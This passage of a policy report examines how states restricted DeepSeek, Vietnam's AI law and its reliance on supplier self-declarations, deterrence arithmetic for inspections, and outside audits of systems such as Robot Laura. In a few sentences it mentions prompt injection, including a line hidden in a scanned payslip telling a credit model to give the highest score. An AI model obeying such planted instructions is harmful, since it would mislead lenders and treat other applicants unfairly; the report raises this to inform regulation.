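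| Taiwan | Cabinet principles on products that endanger national cybersecurity | Use by public bodies, state schools and firms, and critical infrastructure | In force in June 2026 |
| Australia | Protective Security Policy Framework | DeepSeek's products, apps and web services on federal systems and devices | Still listed in August 2026 |
| India | Finance ministry circular | AI tools on office computers and devices | Described as binding in January 2026 |

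The dates for Italy and India come from Christakis and Raj. Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, gives the status of the South Korean case in *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* and of the Taiwanese case in *Ministry of Digital Affairs order blocking use of DeepSeek products*. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF* is the official list of directions that bind federal departments.

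### Making the supplier prove its case

Of these procedures, Italy's is the most useful to a state without auditors. Regulators usually have to find a fault in a product before they can act, but the GDPR requires any company that serves people in the EU to cooperate with the regulator, tell users what it does with their data, have a legal ground for each use, and appoint a representative in the Union. Failing to do these things is itself a breach of the law, so the Garante did not have to prove that anyone had misused an Italian's data.

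The Garante gathered most of its evidence by visiting DeepSeek's website and reading the company's own statements, and it inspected no servers. The website worked in Italy, which showed that DeepSeek was serving people there. DeepSeek's reply to the Garante had left the main questions unanswered, and the company had no representative in the EU. Its privacy policy was only in English and did not give a specific legal ground for each use of personal data. According to the policy, DeepSeek stored the data in China, which the Garante treated as a breach of the duty to keep data secure.

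To satisfy a regulator of this kind, a supplier must state in writing what data it collects, where the data go, who else receives them and whether it trains on them. It must also name someone who can receive official orders. Suppose the regulator in country D put these questions to the suppliers of all 240 important systems. If an official spent one day on each system, including a brief check of where it sends its traffic, the work would take 48 person-weeks, or 14% of the office's year. Full audits of the same systems would take 1,440 person-weeks, more than four years' work for the whole office.

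The method depends on the supplier wanting to stay in the market. DeepSeek cooperated with South Korea but resisted Italy. Christakis and Raj attribute this to stricter Korean rules on local representatives, the PIPC's record, which includes ordering a company to destroy AI models, and perhaps the value of the Korean market. The last explanation is doubtful, since Microsoft found minimal use of DeepSeek in South Korea. Country D would have neither the PIPC's record nor a large market, so a supplier might not respond to it.

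A narrow demand may work better than a broad one. On 21 May 2025 the Greek authority ordered DeepSeek to appoint an EU representative, and the company did so within a week. Greece had the advantage of being in the EU, where many other authorities were already investigating. Still, anyone can easily check whether a company has appointed a representative, which leaves the company little room to dispute it.

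False answers from the company are a harder problem. The Korean investigators could compare the company's account with the app's traffic, but traffic does not show what happens to a user's question after the company receives it. Christakis, in *DeepSeek and the China data question*, doubts that European authorities can confirm whether DeepSeek excludes a user's data from training when the user asks it to.

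A supplier's documents can also mislead a regulator in ways that hurt the supplier. DeepSeek stated in its policy that it collected "keystroke patterns or rhythms", and the US state of Oregon cited this as a reason for blocking the app on state systems. DeepSeek later told the PIPC that it had written the passage before deciding what to collect and had never gathered such data. The Italian case shows why a regulator should save a dated copy of whatever it relies on. In its order, the Garante dated the policy December 2025, ten months after the order itself, and Christakis writes that the December 2024 policy did not mention where DeepSeek stored data.

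The regulator also needs the right legal ground. Berlin's data protection authority accused DeepSeek of unlawfully transferring data to China. Christakis argues that the GDPR's transfer rules do not apply when a foreign company collects data directly from users, but that the security and transparency duties Italy invoked do. A country that copied Berlin's reasoning in its own order might lose in court even if its concern was justified.

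Above all, good paperwork does not show that a product is secure. DeepSeek reportedly had fewer than 200 employees when its app became popular, and a company that small may answer security questions badly because it has no compliance department. A large supplier with good lawyers could answer every question and still sell an assistant that follows instructions someone has planted in a letter it processes.

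### Enforcing a restriction

A government can try to enforce a ban through the app stores. DeepSeek removed its own app from the Italian stores, but Germany had to rely on Apple and Google. In June 2025, Berlin's authority notified both companies under the EU's Digital Services Act that the app was illegal content, and both declined to remove it. Removing the app would not have blocked the website or deleted copies already on people's phones. Removal also does little about phones that come with DeepSeek installed.

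An office can block DeepSeek's addresses on its own network, as several South Korean ministries did. The US Defense Department blocked them on 28 January 2025, after staff had used the chatbot for about two days. Setting up the block takes a technician a few minutes, but an employee can get around it by using a personal phone on mobile data.

Administrators can delete the app from devices the state manages centrally and block reinstallation. Canada's shared IT agency, which serves 43 federal departments, restricted DeepSeek on every mobile device under its control. In a country where officials work on their own phones, no administrator can do this, and the ban is mostly an instruction to staff.

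Purchasing rules cover products that a list of blocked addresses would miss. A ministry can require each bidder to name the base model and every company that will receive its data, and can cancel the contract if the answer proves false. These rules apply only to purchased products, so they don't cover free apps.

### The app and the weights

All these methods work best against DeepSeek's own service. The company also published its weights under the MIT licence, which lets others use, alter and sell them, so the same model can reach an office in several ways:

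| How the model reaches the office | Who receives the questions | Does blocking DeepSeek's app and website stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app or website | DeepSeek, in China | Yes, on devices and networks the office controls |
| A product that passes questions on to DeepSeek | The product's supplier and DeepSeek | Usually not, because the office's computers contact only the supplier |
| Another company's service, running the weights | That company | No |
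| A copy of the weights on the office's own server | Nobody outside, unless other software sends them | No |

The third route could be a product like the labour ministry's "CivicChat", whose name doesn't reveal which model it uses. The second route is worse for confidentiality, because the ministry would be sending its questions to the company it had banned.

Where users' data goes is a separate problem from flaws in the model's weights. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet, with over a million lines, including chat histories and secret keys. An office running the weights on its own server would have had no data in that database, but its model would still have the vulnerability to hijacking that the American tests found. Christakis adds that the official download of R1 asks the user for permission to run its own Python code, a risk that app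 users do not face.

The remedies differ too. A ministry worried about its data can block the service, choose another host, or run the model on its own server. If it is worried about the weights, it has to restrict what the system can do, test it, or choose another model.

Some restrictions do cover weights. In August 2025 the University of Idaho, acting on requirements from the US Department of Energy, banned DeepSeek's downloadable models from all devices the department owned. An administrator can search those devices for known files, but would miss a compressed or fine-tuned derivative. The Victorian Government's *Direction on the use of DeepSeek products, applications and web services* covers anything that DeepSeek supplies "directly or indirectly". That might include the original weights on another company's server, but it is much less clear whether it includes a model that a student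 has fine-tuned from them.

Fedasiuk warns that a general American ban on Chinese models would be unenforceable and could also cover thousands of derivative models whose makers have no connection with China's security services.

The same distinction matters when judging whether the bans worked. Christakis and Raj conclude that they did not slow DeepSeek worldwide, and cite a 960% rise in downloads of its models from Hugging Face in the nine months after R1's release. But these are downloads of weights, which most of the bans did not cover. The app's popularity outside the West is better evidence, though European bans were always unlikely to affect what people use in Ethiopia. Christakis and Raj also credit the restrictions with helping to keep DeepSeek's share low in Europe and North America. That is possible, but people there also had plenty of alternatives.

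### Naming a supplier or setting criteria

A government can ban a company by name within days, without a laboratory to test its models. Staff understand the order, and technicians can enforce it by blocking a list of addresses. A ban by name also suits risks that come from a company's position rather than its product. Fedasiuk points out that Chinese law obliges companies to assist state intelligence work, and no test of a model can establish what DeepSeek would do if asked to assist.

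A named ban is limited because it deals with one supplier at a time. Queensland replaced separate policies on TikTok and DeepSeek with a single restricted list in April 2025, according to the Queensland Government's *Restricted applications, products and web services policy* (2025). In October the Australian federal government adopted a general technology standard with a "Deny List". Cyber Daily reports that departments will have to remove any product added to the list later. iTnews' *Home Affairs streamlines risk vetting for gov tech suppliers* quotes an official who promised suppliers an easier assessment but clear security requirements. Australia has thus kept the power to name products while moving more of the work to suppliers.

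Neutral criteria apply to every supplier. A government might require any online AI service that handles official documents to disclose where it stores them, keep them in approved countries and have a local representative. Such a rule would also cover apps released later. But someone has to assess suppliers' answers, and the rule may exclude services that the government wanted to keep. Staff who followed India's circular, for example, lost the use of both ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

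Criteria also help governments answer claims of discrimination. Global Trade Alert's *Federal government prohibits DeepSeek on government devices*, an entry in a database of trade measures, classifies Australia's direction as a procurement restriction on a specific firm. China's foreign ministry responded to the restrictions by denying that China requires companies to collect or store data illegally, as The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Tackles Evolving Info Security Concerns* reports. Italy has a good reply to any charge of bias, because it temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023 on similar grounds and later fined OpenAI €15 million, a penalty that OpenAI has appealed. Taiwan's ministry cannot make that argument because it gave DeepSeek's Chinese origin as part of its reason, though its supporters point to the military threat from China.

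A small state that depends on Chinese loans or network equipment may find even a polite complaint from the Chinese government hard to ignore. Rules that apply equally to companies from every country would not remove all foreign pressure, because they would also bind American companies, and the US government has threatened tariffs over similar European rules.

How much access people lose depends on how far the ban reaches. A ban on office devices would still let students use the app at home, but a ban like Italy's would not. In Taiwan, the legislator Lee Yen-hsiu warned that broad restrictions could harm academic research and students' learning, Taipei Times reports. The loss would be greater where people cannot pay for an alternative. Christakis and Raj quote Bright Simons of Imani, a Ghanaian think tank, who says that Africans cannot afford very expensive solutions and so have to choose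 Meta's Llama or Chinese models.

India limits this loss by combining two measures. Officials keep confidential documents out of every public chatbot, while developers may still run DeepSeek's weights on servers in the country. The ministry then has to pay for a server and someone to maintain it, whereas the app was free.

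## Vietnam's AI law and rules that rest on the supplier's declaration

Vietnam requires the suppliers of many AI systems to report to the state before launch, whereas regulators questioned DeepSeek only after people had begun using its app. Vietnam's National Assembly adopted the Law on Artificial Intelligence on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. Each supplier classifies the risk of its own system and must notify the Ministry of Science and Technology if that risk is medium or high. For most high-risk systems, the supplier may also assess its own compliance. Officials do most of their checking afterwards, if they check at all.

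### Who has to do what

The law divides responsibility by what each party does. VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an English translation on the government's news site, defines a provider as anyone who markets a system or puts it into use under their own name, even if somebody else built it. A developer designs, trains or fine-tunes a model or system and controls the method, the data or the weights.

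A high-risk system can cause significant harm to people's lives, health or rights, or to national security. A medium-risk system may mislead or manipulate people who don't realise that they are dealing with AI. All others are low-risk. The duties differ as follows:

| | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to the ministry before launch | Required | Required | Not required |
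| Conformity assessment (a check against the law's requirements) | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Local contact for a foreign provider | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Inspection | Periodic, or on signs of a violation | Reports, random samples or independent assessments | After incidents or complaints, or when safety requires it |

Decree 142, in force since 1 May 2026, sets out the details. The article that Nam Dương reproduces in *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?* makes the provider legally responsible for the accuracy and truthfulness of its classification.

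The prime minister decides which systems are high-risk. Vietnam Briefing's *46 High-Risk AI Systems to Face Enhanced Regulatory Oversight in Vietnam* counts 31 in transport, seven in ethnic affairs and religion, three in education, two each in healthcare and banking, and one in the courts. According to LuatVietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), at least 33 of the 46 qualify for self-assessment, including surgical robots and self-driving vehicles, which could kill someone if they fail. But a system that automatically stops benefit payments under ethnic policy on suspicion of fraud needs certification by an outside body.

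It is too early to judge the law by its enforcement, because in late 2026 most suppliers of high-risk systems still had time to comply. The list of high-risk systems took effect on 15 August 2026. Systems already in use by then have until 1 March 2027, or 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. Systems launched in the six months after the list took effect also have until 1 March 2027. Officials can order a system's suspension before these deadlines only if they find a risk of serious harm.

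### Open-source models

The drafters considered special treatment for open-source models but dropped it. VIBonline's *Du thao Luat Tri tue nhan tao v2.0* (2025), a draft dated 6 October 2025, did not count someone as a provider for publishing a system as open source without a commercial purpose. VIBonline's *Du thao Luat Tri tue nhan tao v5.0* (2025), dated four days later, defined open source in terms of a licence to use, change and pass on the code, the weights and any training data. The adopted law contains neither the exemption nor the definition.

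This matters less than it seems because Decree 142 classifies a model only when it is part of a particular system. Alibaba does not have to classify Qwen when it uploads the weights, but a firm that sells a product built on Qwen under its own name must classify that product. This division is sensible for a regulator, since the seller usually has a customer in the country and the uploader may not.

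The law works less well for open weights after an accident. It requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system that causes a serious incident, but nobody can recall published weights, even if the seller withdraws its product.

### A foreign credit-scoring tool

Suppose a foreign firm fine-tunes an 8-billion-weight Qwen model on old loan applications. It sells the result to a Vietnamese bank as "LoanLens", which reads an applicant's documents and estimates whether the person will repay. The bank starts using it in October 2026. Once the deadlines have passed, the law applies as follows if LoanLens is high-risk:

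| Step | Who acts | What the state has |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the risk class | The firm, as provider | A self-declaration |
| Notice to the ministry | The firm | A record of that self-declaration |
| Conformity assessment | The firm, or an assessor it hires | A second self-declaration, or an assessor's report |
| Naming a local contact | The firm | A name that an official can check with one telephone call |
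| Reviewing the class after a risky change | The bank and the firm | Nothing, unless they report the change |
| Reporting a serious incident | The firm and the bank | A report that officials have to verify |
| Inspection | The ministry | An official check |

The firm's duties depend almost entirely on the first step. LoanLens is high-risk only if it makes the final decision, the bank lends without a credit officer's independent approval, and the loan reaches an amount set by the State Bank of Vietnam, the central bank. If the firm declares that an officer approves every loan, LoanLens is no longer classed as high-risk. It is then probably low-risk, since applicants never talk to it, and the firm does not have to provide the ministry with a notice, an assessment or a local contact.

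That one statement describes what happens inside the bank, which a foreign software firm may not know. Suppose the bank makes 60,000 loans a year and has two credit officers who each work 1,680 hours. They have less than three and a half minutes per loan, so their approval is unlikely to be meaningfully independent. An official could work this out from the number of loans and the officers' total hours, without inspecting the software.

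The bank could also put its own brand name on LoanLens, which would make the bank the provider. That would help the regulator, because a local company that could lose its licence would then be answerable for the declaration.

If LoanLens is high-risk, the firm can assess its own risk management, data quality, logs and arrangements for human control. The law does not require any particular security test. An applicant might hide a line in a scanned payslip telling the model to give the highest score, and the firm could honestly complete its assessment without testing for this. Hiring an outside assessor might also be hard. VCI Legal's *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026), a law firm's guide from 12 May, found it unclear which organisations were licensed to do the work. The online portal for notices was not yet running at that point.

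The state can write to the local contact but may not be able to fine anyone in Vietnam. Only systems that need outside certification require a commercial presence or an authorised representative in the country, and neither banking system on the list needs that certification. The government also dropped a requirement for local operations from the draft decree before the prime minister signed it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines concerning local operations requirement in decree implementing Law on Artificial Intelligence*.

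VCI Legal says the provider has 72 hours to report a serious incident, such as one that causes loss of life, property damage or a significant breach of privacy. MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026) notes that this part of the decree is less strict than the draft. A leak of 10,000 loan applications would presumably qualify, but one unfair loan refusal probably would not. Customer complaints may reveal smaller failures. VietnamPlus' *Central bank moves to tighten AI use in banking* describes draft rules that would let customers complain about AI-based decisions and require the bank to have a person handle each case.

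Inspectors can obtain the technical file, the system's logs and the training data, but it is unclear whether they can demand the weights as "other necessary information". A provider's ordinary duty to explain its system does not cover source code or "parameter sets", which include the weights. Qwen's original weights are public, but an auditor looking for a backdoor would also need the firm's fine-tuned version to compare with them.

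If a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone followed the rules, the bank must compensate the victim and can then seek reimbursement from the firm. The bank therefore has a financial reason to question the firm's claims before it signs a contract. This liability rule is also the law's best way of dealing with a distant supplier, because the injured customer can sue a bank in the same country.

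### What the state gains from unchecked declarations

Even an unchecked declaration adds an entry to a list that the state can use. If the notices name the base model, officials can search the list, like a bill of materials, for products that share a flawed model. The law doesn't require notices to name the base model. It does provide for a public portal, which Viet An Law, a Vietnamese firm, says will publish AI systems and the penalties imposed on violators, with exemptions for internal systems of the Communist Party and the defence and security agencies.

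The declaration also names someone who is answerable for it, so the ministry can write to the firm on the day a complaint arrives. Without a declaration, the ministry would first have to establish who supplies LoanLens, as the regulator did in the labour ministry's chatbot case.

A false declaration is a violation in itself. If the firm claimed that officers approve every loan but the logs show loans paid out within seconds, the ministry can order reclassification or suspend the system. It does not have to prove that LoanLens treated anyone unfairly, which would take much longer. The written claim also makes it harder for the firm to deny in court that it promised human approval.

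Finally, officials can compare declarations to choose what to inspect. If nine banks report that the same tool decides loans automatically and a tenth says its officers decide, the tenth is worth inspecting. So is a bank that says its officers decide but handles more loans than they could plausibly review. These comparisons require few resources, but they are less likely to catch suppliers who lie consistently, and they cannot reveal a system that nobody reported.

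The list has a serious gap because suppliers of low-risk systems don't have to notify the ministry. A firm that wrongly classifies a high-risk system as low-risk therefore leaves no entry to check. It also avoids the random sampling that the law prescribes for medium-risk systems, so a supplier with something to hide can choose the category least likely to be inspected.

### When random inspection deters a false declaration

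A firm that cares only about money will tell the truth if the expected penalty exceeds what it saves by lying:

chance of inspection × penalty > saving from non-compliance

Suppose the regulator in country D has declarations for all 240 important systems, and checking one takes a person-week. If the office sets aside 48 of its 336 person-weeks, it can inspect 48 systems chosen at random, so each has a 20% chance of inspection. If a firm saves $10,000 by falsely declaring its system low-risk, the penalty must exceed $50,000 to make the false declaration unprofitable on average. This calculation assumes that every inspection of a false declaration uncovers it and that the state collects the penalty.

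Vietnam's AI law leaves the government to set fines. An earlier draft of the law capped them at 2 billion dong (about $76,000) for organisations, according to VietNamNet's *AI law draft sets out strict penalties and fake content warnings*. A later draft decree for the digital technology industry sets a maximum of 200 million dong (about $7,600) and allows suspensions of up to 24 months, according to index.vn's *Draft regulation proposes maximum administrative fines of up to 200 million VND*. This decree may not cover breaches of the AI law. The dollar figures use the exchange rate from Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam may fine data violators up to $7,600* (2026), a report on other proposed fines.

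If country D adopted these amounts, and a six-month suspension cost the firm $50,000 in lost profit, the results would be:

| Supplier and penalty | Expected penalty at a 20% chance of inspection | More than the $10,000 saved? |
|---|---|---|
| Local firm, fine of $7,600 | $1,520 | No |
| Local firm, fine of $76,000 | $15,200 | Yes |
| Local firm, fine of $7,600 and six-month suspension | $11,520 | Yes |
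| Foreign firm, fine of $76,000, of which the state collects one in 20 | $760 | No |
| Foreign firm, fine of $7,600, of which the state collects one in 20, and six-month suspension | $10,076 | Barely |
| Unknown firm, any penalty | $0 | No |

With a maximum fine of $7,600, even inspecting every system every year would not be enough to deter a firm, because it could pay the fine and still come out $2,400 ahead. If the maximum fine were $76,000, inspecting 32 of the 240 systems a year would be enough.

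Inspectors will also miss some false declarations. If they catch only 60%, a local firm's expected cost from the small fine plus suspension falls from $11,520 to $6,912, and the office would have to inspect 70 systems instead of 48 to restore the deterrent. Training inspectors to read logs may therefore be worth more than hiring another person to make more visits.

A fine hardly matters to a foreign firm if the state can't collect it. *Free, Open, and Untouchable?* (Cerqueira Da Costa, 2026) gives the example of Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company that refused to pay fines of about €100 million from five European regulators. Raising the inspection rate doesn't help much if fines go uncollected. If the state collects one in 20 of its $76,000 fines, the expected penalty is $3,800 even when it inspects every firm.

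A suspension works better because the regulator can enforce it against the bank. The bank has to switch LoanLens off, and the firm loses that income wherever it is based. But this works only on suppliers that earn money in the country. A student abroad who gives away a fine-tuned model loses nothing if a bank stops using it. An unknown supplier has no declaration to inspect, so it won't be inspected and the size of the penalty doesn't matter.

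The regulator can instead penalise the deployer. Suppose a bank saves $5,000 a year by using an unregistered tool, and the regulator inspects one bank in five each year. A fine of more than $25,000 on the bank would remove the advantage, whoever made the tool. The regulator knows where its banks are and can choose which to inspect from its licence records instead of from a list that suppliers compile.

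If the office inspects only systems that appear dangerous, other suppliers will learn not to expect an inspection. It should therefore reserve part of its random sample for systems declared low-risk, which Vietnamese law allows it to inspect when safety requires it. The calculation also depends on suppliers knowing the odds of inspection, so the office should publish the number of inspections it carried out and the penalties for firms that made false declarations.

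### Open-source models under the EU's AI Act

The European Union gives open-source developers lighter duties than Vietnam's general rules appear to, but it also relies heavily on what they declare. According to Cerqueira Da Costa, a developer qualifies by using a free and open licence and publishing technical components of the model. The exemptions shrink as the risk of a use grows. An open licence does not exempt a credit-scoring tool such as LoanLens, because the EU's AI Act treats software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Unlike Vietnam's list, that category does not depend on whether the software makes the final decision.

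Cerqueira Da Costa argues that regulators can't check developers' claims about openness or computing power, and will probably read their self-assessments without verifying or challenging them. He also thinks the EU lacks leverage over companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba when they give models away. A closed provider that ignores the law could lose European customers, but a publisher of free weights loses no revenue and can't stop Europeans from downloading them. When Meta declined to release some models officially in the EU, people there could still get them from other sites.

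He is probably right about leverage, but he underestimates what outsiders can check. He cites a count of Chinese open models in which 97% had permissive licences and only 12% disclosed basic training data. Those figures were compiled from public information, and a regulator could do the same. The figures also show less law-breaking than he suggests, because the Act's test of openness concerns the weights, the model's design and information about its use. Developers must, however, separately publish a summary of the training data.

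Outsiders can only partly check a developer's claim about computing power. If a developer says it trained a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, the rule of thumb given earlier puts the total at 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, below the European threshold of 10²⁵. Anyone can count the weights in the published file. But if the developer actually used 30 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.26 × 10²⁵, above the threshold, and no one could tell from the file.

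Cerqueira Da Costa's criticism is a forecast, because he wrote in April 2026, before the European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models at least concentrates on the right moment, since it encourages developers to put safeguards, documentation and warnings to later users in place before release. Özcan and colleagues note that the code does this in recognition of how hard it is to monitor an open-weight model afterwards.

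### India's choice of guidelines

India decided in 2025 that it did not need a general AI law for the time being. That November, its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published guidelines that rely on existing laws, such as those on data protection and consumer rights, and on voluntary measures by companies. The guidelines also propose a national database of AI incidents.

Under this approach, the firm behind LoanLens would not have to declare a risk class or notify an AI ministry. The lender would answer to its financial supervisor, as it does for the rest of its business. This is more practical than creating a new AI office because the supervisor already knows the banks, can enter their premises and can punish them. It also avoids building a portal and collecting notices that nobody has time to read.

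However, no one holds a list covering all sectors, so if the same flawed derivative is running in a bank, a clinic and a benefits office, three regulators may each discover it separately. Voluntary measures also place the greatest burden on the suppliers who least need supervision. India can partly make up for this because companies want access to its market. Cai and Guan observe that its market size and digital public infrastructure give it influence that smaller countries lack.

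### What a smaller market can borrow

Vietnam's definition of a provider is worth copying almost word for word. It makes the company that puts its name on a product responsible, however many intermediaries altered the model, so the regulator does not have to find, for example, a student who fine-tuned it. The law's rules on legal responsibility for the declaration, incident reports and compensation by the deployer would also work in a small country.

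The notice should cover more systems and ask for different facts. Country D could require one from every deployer in health, finance and public benefits, including those that consider their system low-risk. Each notice would list the product, the provider, the base model, the host and a local contact. Buyers and funders can require the same facts in their contracts. If each of the 960 versions a year needs a notice and each notice takes an official 20 minutes, the work takes eight person-weeks. Adding the 48 random inspections brings the total to 56 person-weeks, or a sixth of the office's year.

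Two smaller provisions of the Vietnamese law would reduce the burden on local firms. The law gives start-ups and small businesses free model documents and self-assessment tools, and encourages cooperation with other countries on recognising conformity assessments. Most small states, however, would be unable to copy Vietnam's plan to run important applications in essential sectors on national computing infrastructure.

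Country D could adopt the EU's principle that an open licence does not exempt a model used for a high-risk purpose. It could also copy the EU's broader treatment of credit scoring, so that a loan officer's hurried signature doesn't remove a system from oversight.

A country can start with India's approach before its parliament passes any legislation. Cai and Guan recommend phased rules for countries with little capacity. A central bank could start by ordering the lenders it supervises to report their AI tools and any serious failures, and the health ministry could do the same for hospitals. Both should use the same form from the start so that a future AI office can merge the lists without having to collect the information again.

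## Audits carried out in Latin America, Africa and Asia, and who paid for them

Outside auditors have examined few of the AI systems in use in Latin America, Africa and Asia. The most detailed results come from work funded by development banks or aid agencies.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, count fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments in Latin America, Africa and Asia over ten years. In Latin America alone, researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms, mostly in welfare, health, education, justice and public security. The researchers often could not find out who runs a system or whether it is still in use.

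The Eticas Foundation published this review in July 2026. The review discloses that the foundation is the non-profit arm of Eticas, which sells AI audits, and that Galdon Clavell is president of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors. Its main recommendation, that funders should require independent evaluation, would probably bring Eticas more work. But if the review's claim that audits are rare were false, a critic could easily refute it by naming audits left out of the review.

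### What the count includes

The review covers two kinds of independent audit. In a second-party audit, the auditor works for someone with a stake in the system, such as its funder, and usually gets inside access. A third-party auditor has no such client and often lacks inside access. The review uses these labels loosely, calling its best-known audit second-party in the text but third-party in a table.

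To count as an audit, a study must examine the training data, behaviour or effects of one system that is in use or nearly so, and document its findings. This excludes journalism, advocacy, policy surveys and ratings of whole countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard put the total at roughly ten to fifteen audits by the strictest definition.

The cases they describe do not give one clear total. Six are published audits, three in Latin America and three Indian studies of commercial face and speech recognition. Two unpublished Eticas audits bring the total to eight, and three looser studies bring it to eleven. GobLab, a Chilean university laboratory, has also assessed more than a dozen government models, and Eticas has done thirteen light assessments with Germany's development agency. Counting each of those assessments separately would bring the total above 35, so the figure of "fewer than twenty"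 is correct only if such collections are left out or each is counted as one case. Even the higher total would be very small for four regions over a decade.

The auditors got access in very different ways:

| System | How the auditors got access | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Laura, hospital warnings, Brazil | A development bank commissioned the audit and the company agreed | The full report |
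| Child-welfare risk scores, a Latin American country | The system's funder prompted the audit | Nothing until 2026, then a summary without the country's name |
| Facial recognition, Buenos Aires | A court ordered technical examinations | Police-style searches had gone beyond the legal list |
| Prediction of teenage pregnancy, Salta, Argentina | Researchers reconstructed the method from published material | Contaminated training data and a biased database |
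| Welfare records, Telangana, India | Amnesty International asked for access and did not get it | Amnesty's method and its human rights findings |

The Buenos Aires case comes closest to a security finding. The law allowed the system to search only for people on a list of fugitives, but someone had used it to search for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list. Two civil-society organisations brought the case. The court did not need the agreement of any funder or supplier to examine the system, and it declared the system unconstitutional.

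### Robot Laura

Robot Laura warns hospital staff when a patient's condition is likely to get worse. By 2021 it had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits at 40 hospitals and clinics. Eticas audited it for the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), and the IDB's *Robô Laura* (2021) gives the full results. The company behind Robot Laura took part voluntarily, according to an IDB article.

The model uses five sets of vital signs from a 24-hour period, and details such as age, sex and hospital ward, to estimate the patient's risk of dying in hospital. Its developers trained the general version on about 121,000 stays at six hospitals. Each hospital's medical team chooses the score at which the system raises an alert.

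The auditors interviewed the company's staff, read earlier studies, and reviewed how the system handles personal data. The company also gave them 2,874 anonymised records from one hospital in southern Brazil, which it did not name. Each record contained the patient's age, sex and ward, the model's score, the alert threshold, the prediction and the actual outcome. With these records, the auditors could compare predictions with deaths without running the model themselves. They removed seven minors, too few to analyse, and calculated results by age and sex:

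| Patients | Deaths | Deaths the system missed | Patients flagged | Flagged patients who died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 235 | 12 (5.1%) | 420 | 223 (53%) |
| All women | 186 | 11 (5.9%) | 398 | 175 (44%) |
| Men aged 18–39 | 20 | 1 (5.0%) | 28 | 19 (68%) |
| Women aged 18–39 | 12 | 1 (8.3%) | 28 | 11 (39%) |
| Men aged 40–59 | 60 | 2 (3.3%) | 102 | 58 (57%) |
| Women aged 40–59 | 52 | 4 (7.7%) | 114 | 48 (42%) |

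The system flagged 818 patients, almost twice as many as died, and missed 23 of the 421 deaths. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe this as a deliberate choice to accept more false alarms so that the system would miss fewer patients. Some apparent false alarms may be successes, since staff who reacted to the alert may have saved the patient.

One recommendation was to warn hospitals that the system underestimates the risk for women aged 18 to 39. The evidence is thin because it rests on one missed death among 12 women, compared with one among 20 men of the same age. The audit also cites the low share of flagged young women who died, but that indicates false alarms rather than missed patients. The gap between men and women aged 40 to 59 rests on six missed deaths in total. These results justify testing more records, but they are not enough to warn doctors that the system underestimates young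 women's risk.

The auditors' other recommendations are sounder. They advised the company to recalibrate the scores near the alert threshold, test the effect on each group, and publish error rates for staff and patients. They also found that the system identified patients by bed number, which makes it fairly easy to work out who they are. Users logged in with an email address, a password and a test to block automated programs. The auditors recommended stronger identity checks, access logs, encryption and hash checks on files.

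This advice is sensible, but it came from interviews and a review of the system's arrangements. Neither method can show whether an intruder could alter a patient's readings and suppress an alert.

### A score of 0.94 and one missed child in four

Eticas delivered another audit in March 2020, to a Latin American ministry responsible for family policy. The audited system scores 3.9 million children every month, using 280 variables from sources such as the census, school records and criminal records. Local childhood offices get alerts for children whose scores are in the top 5%. The institutions that commissioned the audit never published it, so the only public account is the auditors' own summary in the 2026 review.

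The system's headline score, the area under the ROC curve, was 0.94. This means that, given a random child whom the authorities later separated from their family and a random child whom they did not, the model gives the first a higher score 94% of the time. The score covers every possible alert threshold, so it does not measure how the model performs at the one the offices use. At that threshold, the system flagged 73% of the children who were later separated.

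Separation is rare, at about three children in 1,000. In a group of 100,000 children, the numbers would be roughly as follows:

| | Later separated | Not separated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (the top 5%) | 219 | 4,781 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 81 | 94,919 | 95,000 |
| Total | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |

About 96% of the alerts would concern children who were not separated from their families. The 0.94 does not reveal these false alarms because the measure does not depend on how rare separation is. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say that rarity inflates the figure, which is not strictly correct. Plain accuracy would be an even worse guide, since a system that never flagged a child would be right 99.7% of the time.

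The auditors recommended that officials give caseworkers the 73% figure instead of 0.94. A caseworker who takes 0.94 to mean "94% accurate" may set aside a child who needs help because the system raised no alert.

The developers considered five events as possible proxies for harm to a child and chose separation because the model could predict it best. Many abused children never enter a separation programme, so the system identified children who resembled past separation cases. A better threshold would not have fixed this more basic problem. The system also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although the developers had excluded them from both training and testing.

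### What these audits leave unknown

The summary of the child-welfare audit does not indicate whether an outsider could read or change the records. This matters because the database combines children's school records with their relatives' criminal records. An employee might also look up a neighbour's child, much as someone misused the facial recognition system in Buenos Aires. Good results for accuracy and fairness would not have ruled out either problem.

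The audits show that a funder can help outside auditors gain access. In the child-welfare case, the funder's involvement gave them broad access to data on millions of children. But the funder had paid for the system, so publishing the audit would have embarrassed it too. A third Eticas audit, of a national service that matches job seekers with vacancies, also remains unpublished.

Cost is harder to judge because the review gives no prices and says only that small teams did the work on modest budgets. Two researchers audited Robot Laura with an outside adviser. They held their first interviews in March 2021, and their report is dated December. If each researcher spent a quarter of those nine months on it, the audit took about 20 person-weeks, more than three times the six allowed for each audit in country D. The true figure could be higher or lower. Galdon Clavell and Magaard acknowledge that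 the work is cheap for Eticas because it has done several hundred audits and assessments, so a new team would probably need longer.

### Thirteen lighter assessments

Between 2022 and 2026, Eticas worked with FAIR Forward, a programme of the German development agency GIZ, to assess thirteen systems. The assessments covered security and misuse, along with fairness, privacy, reliability and governance. The systems included landslide warnings in Rwanda, a government-services chatbot in Kenya and a tool that estimates coffee harvests in Uganda.

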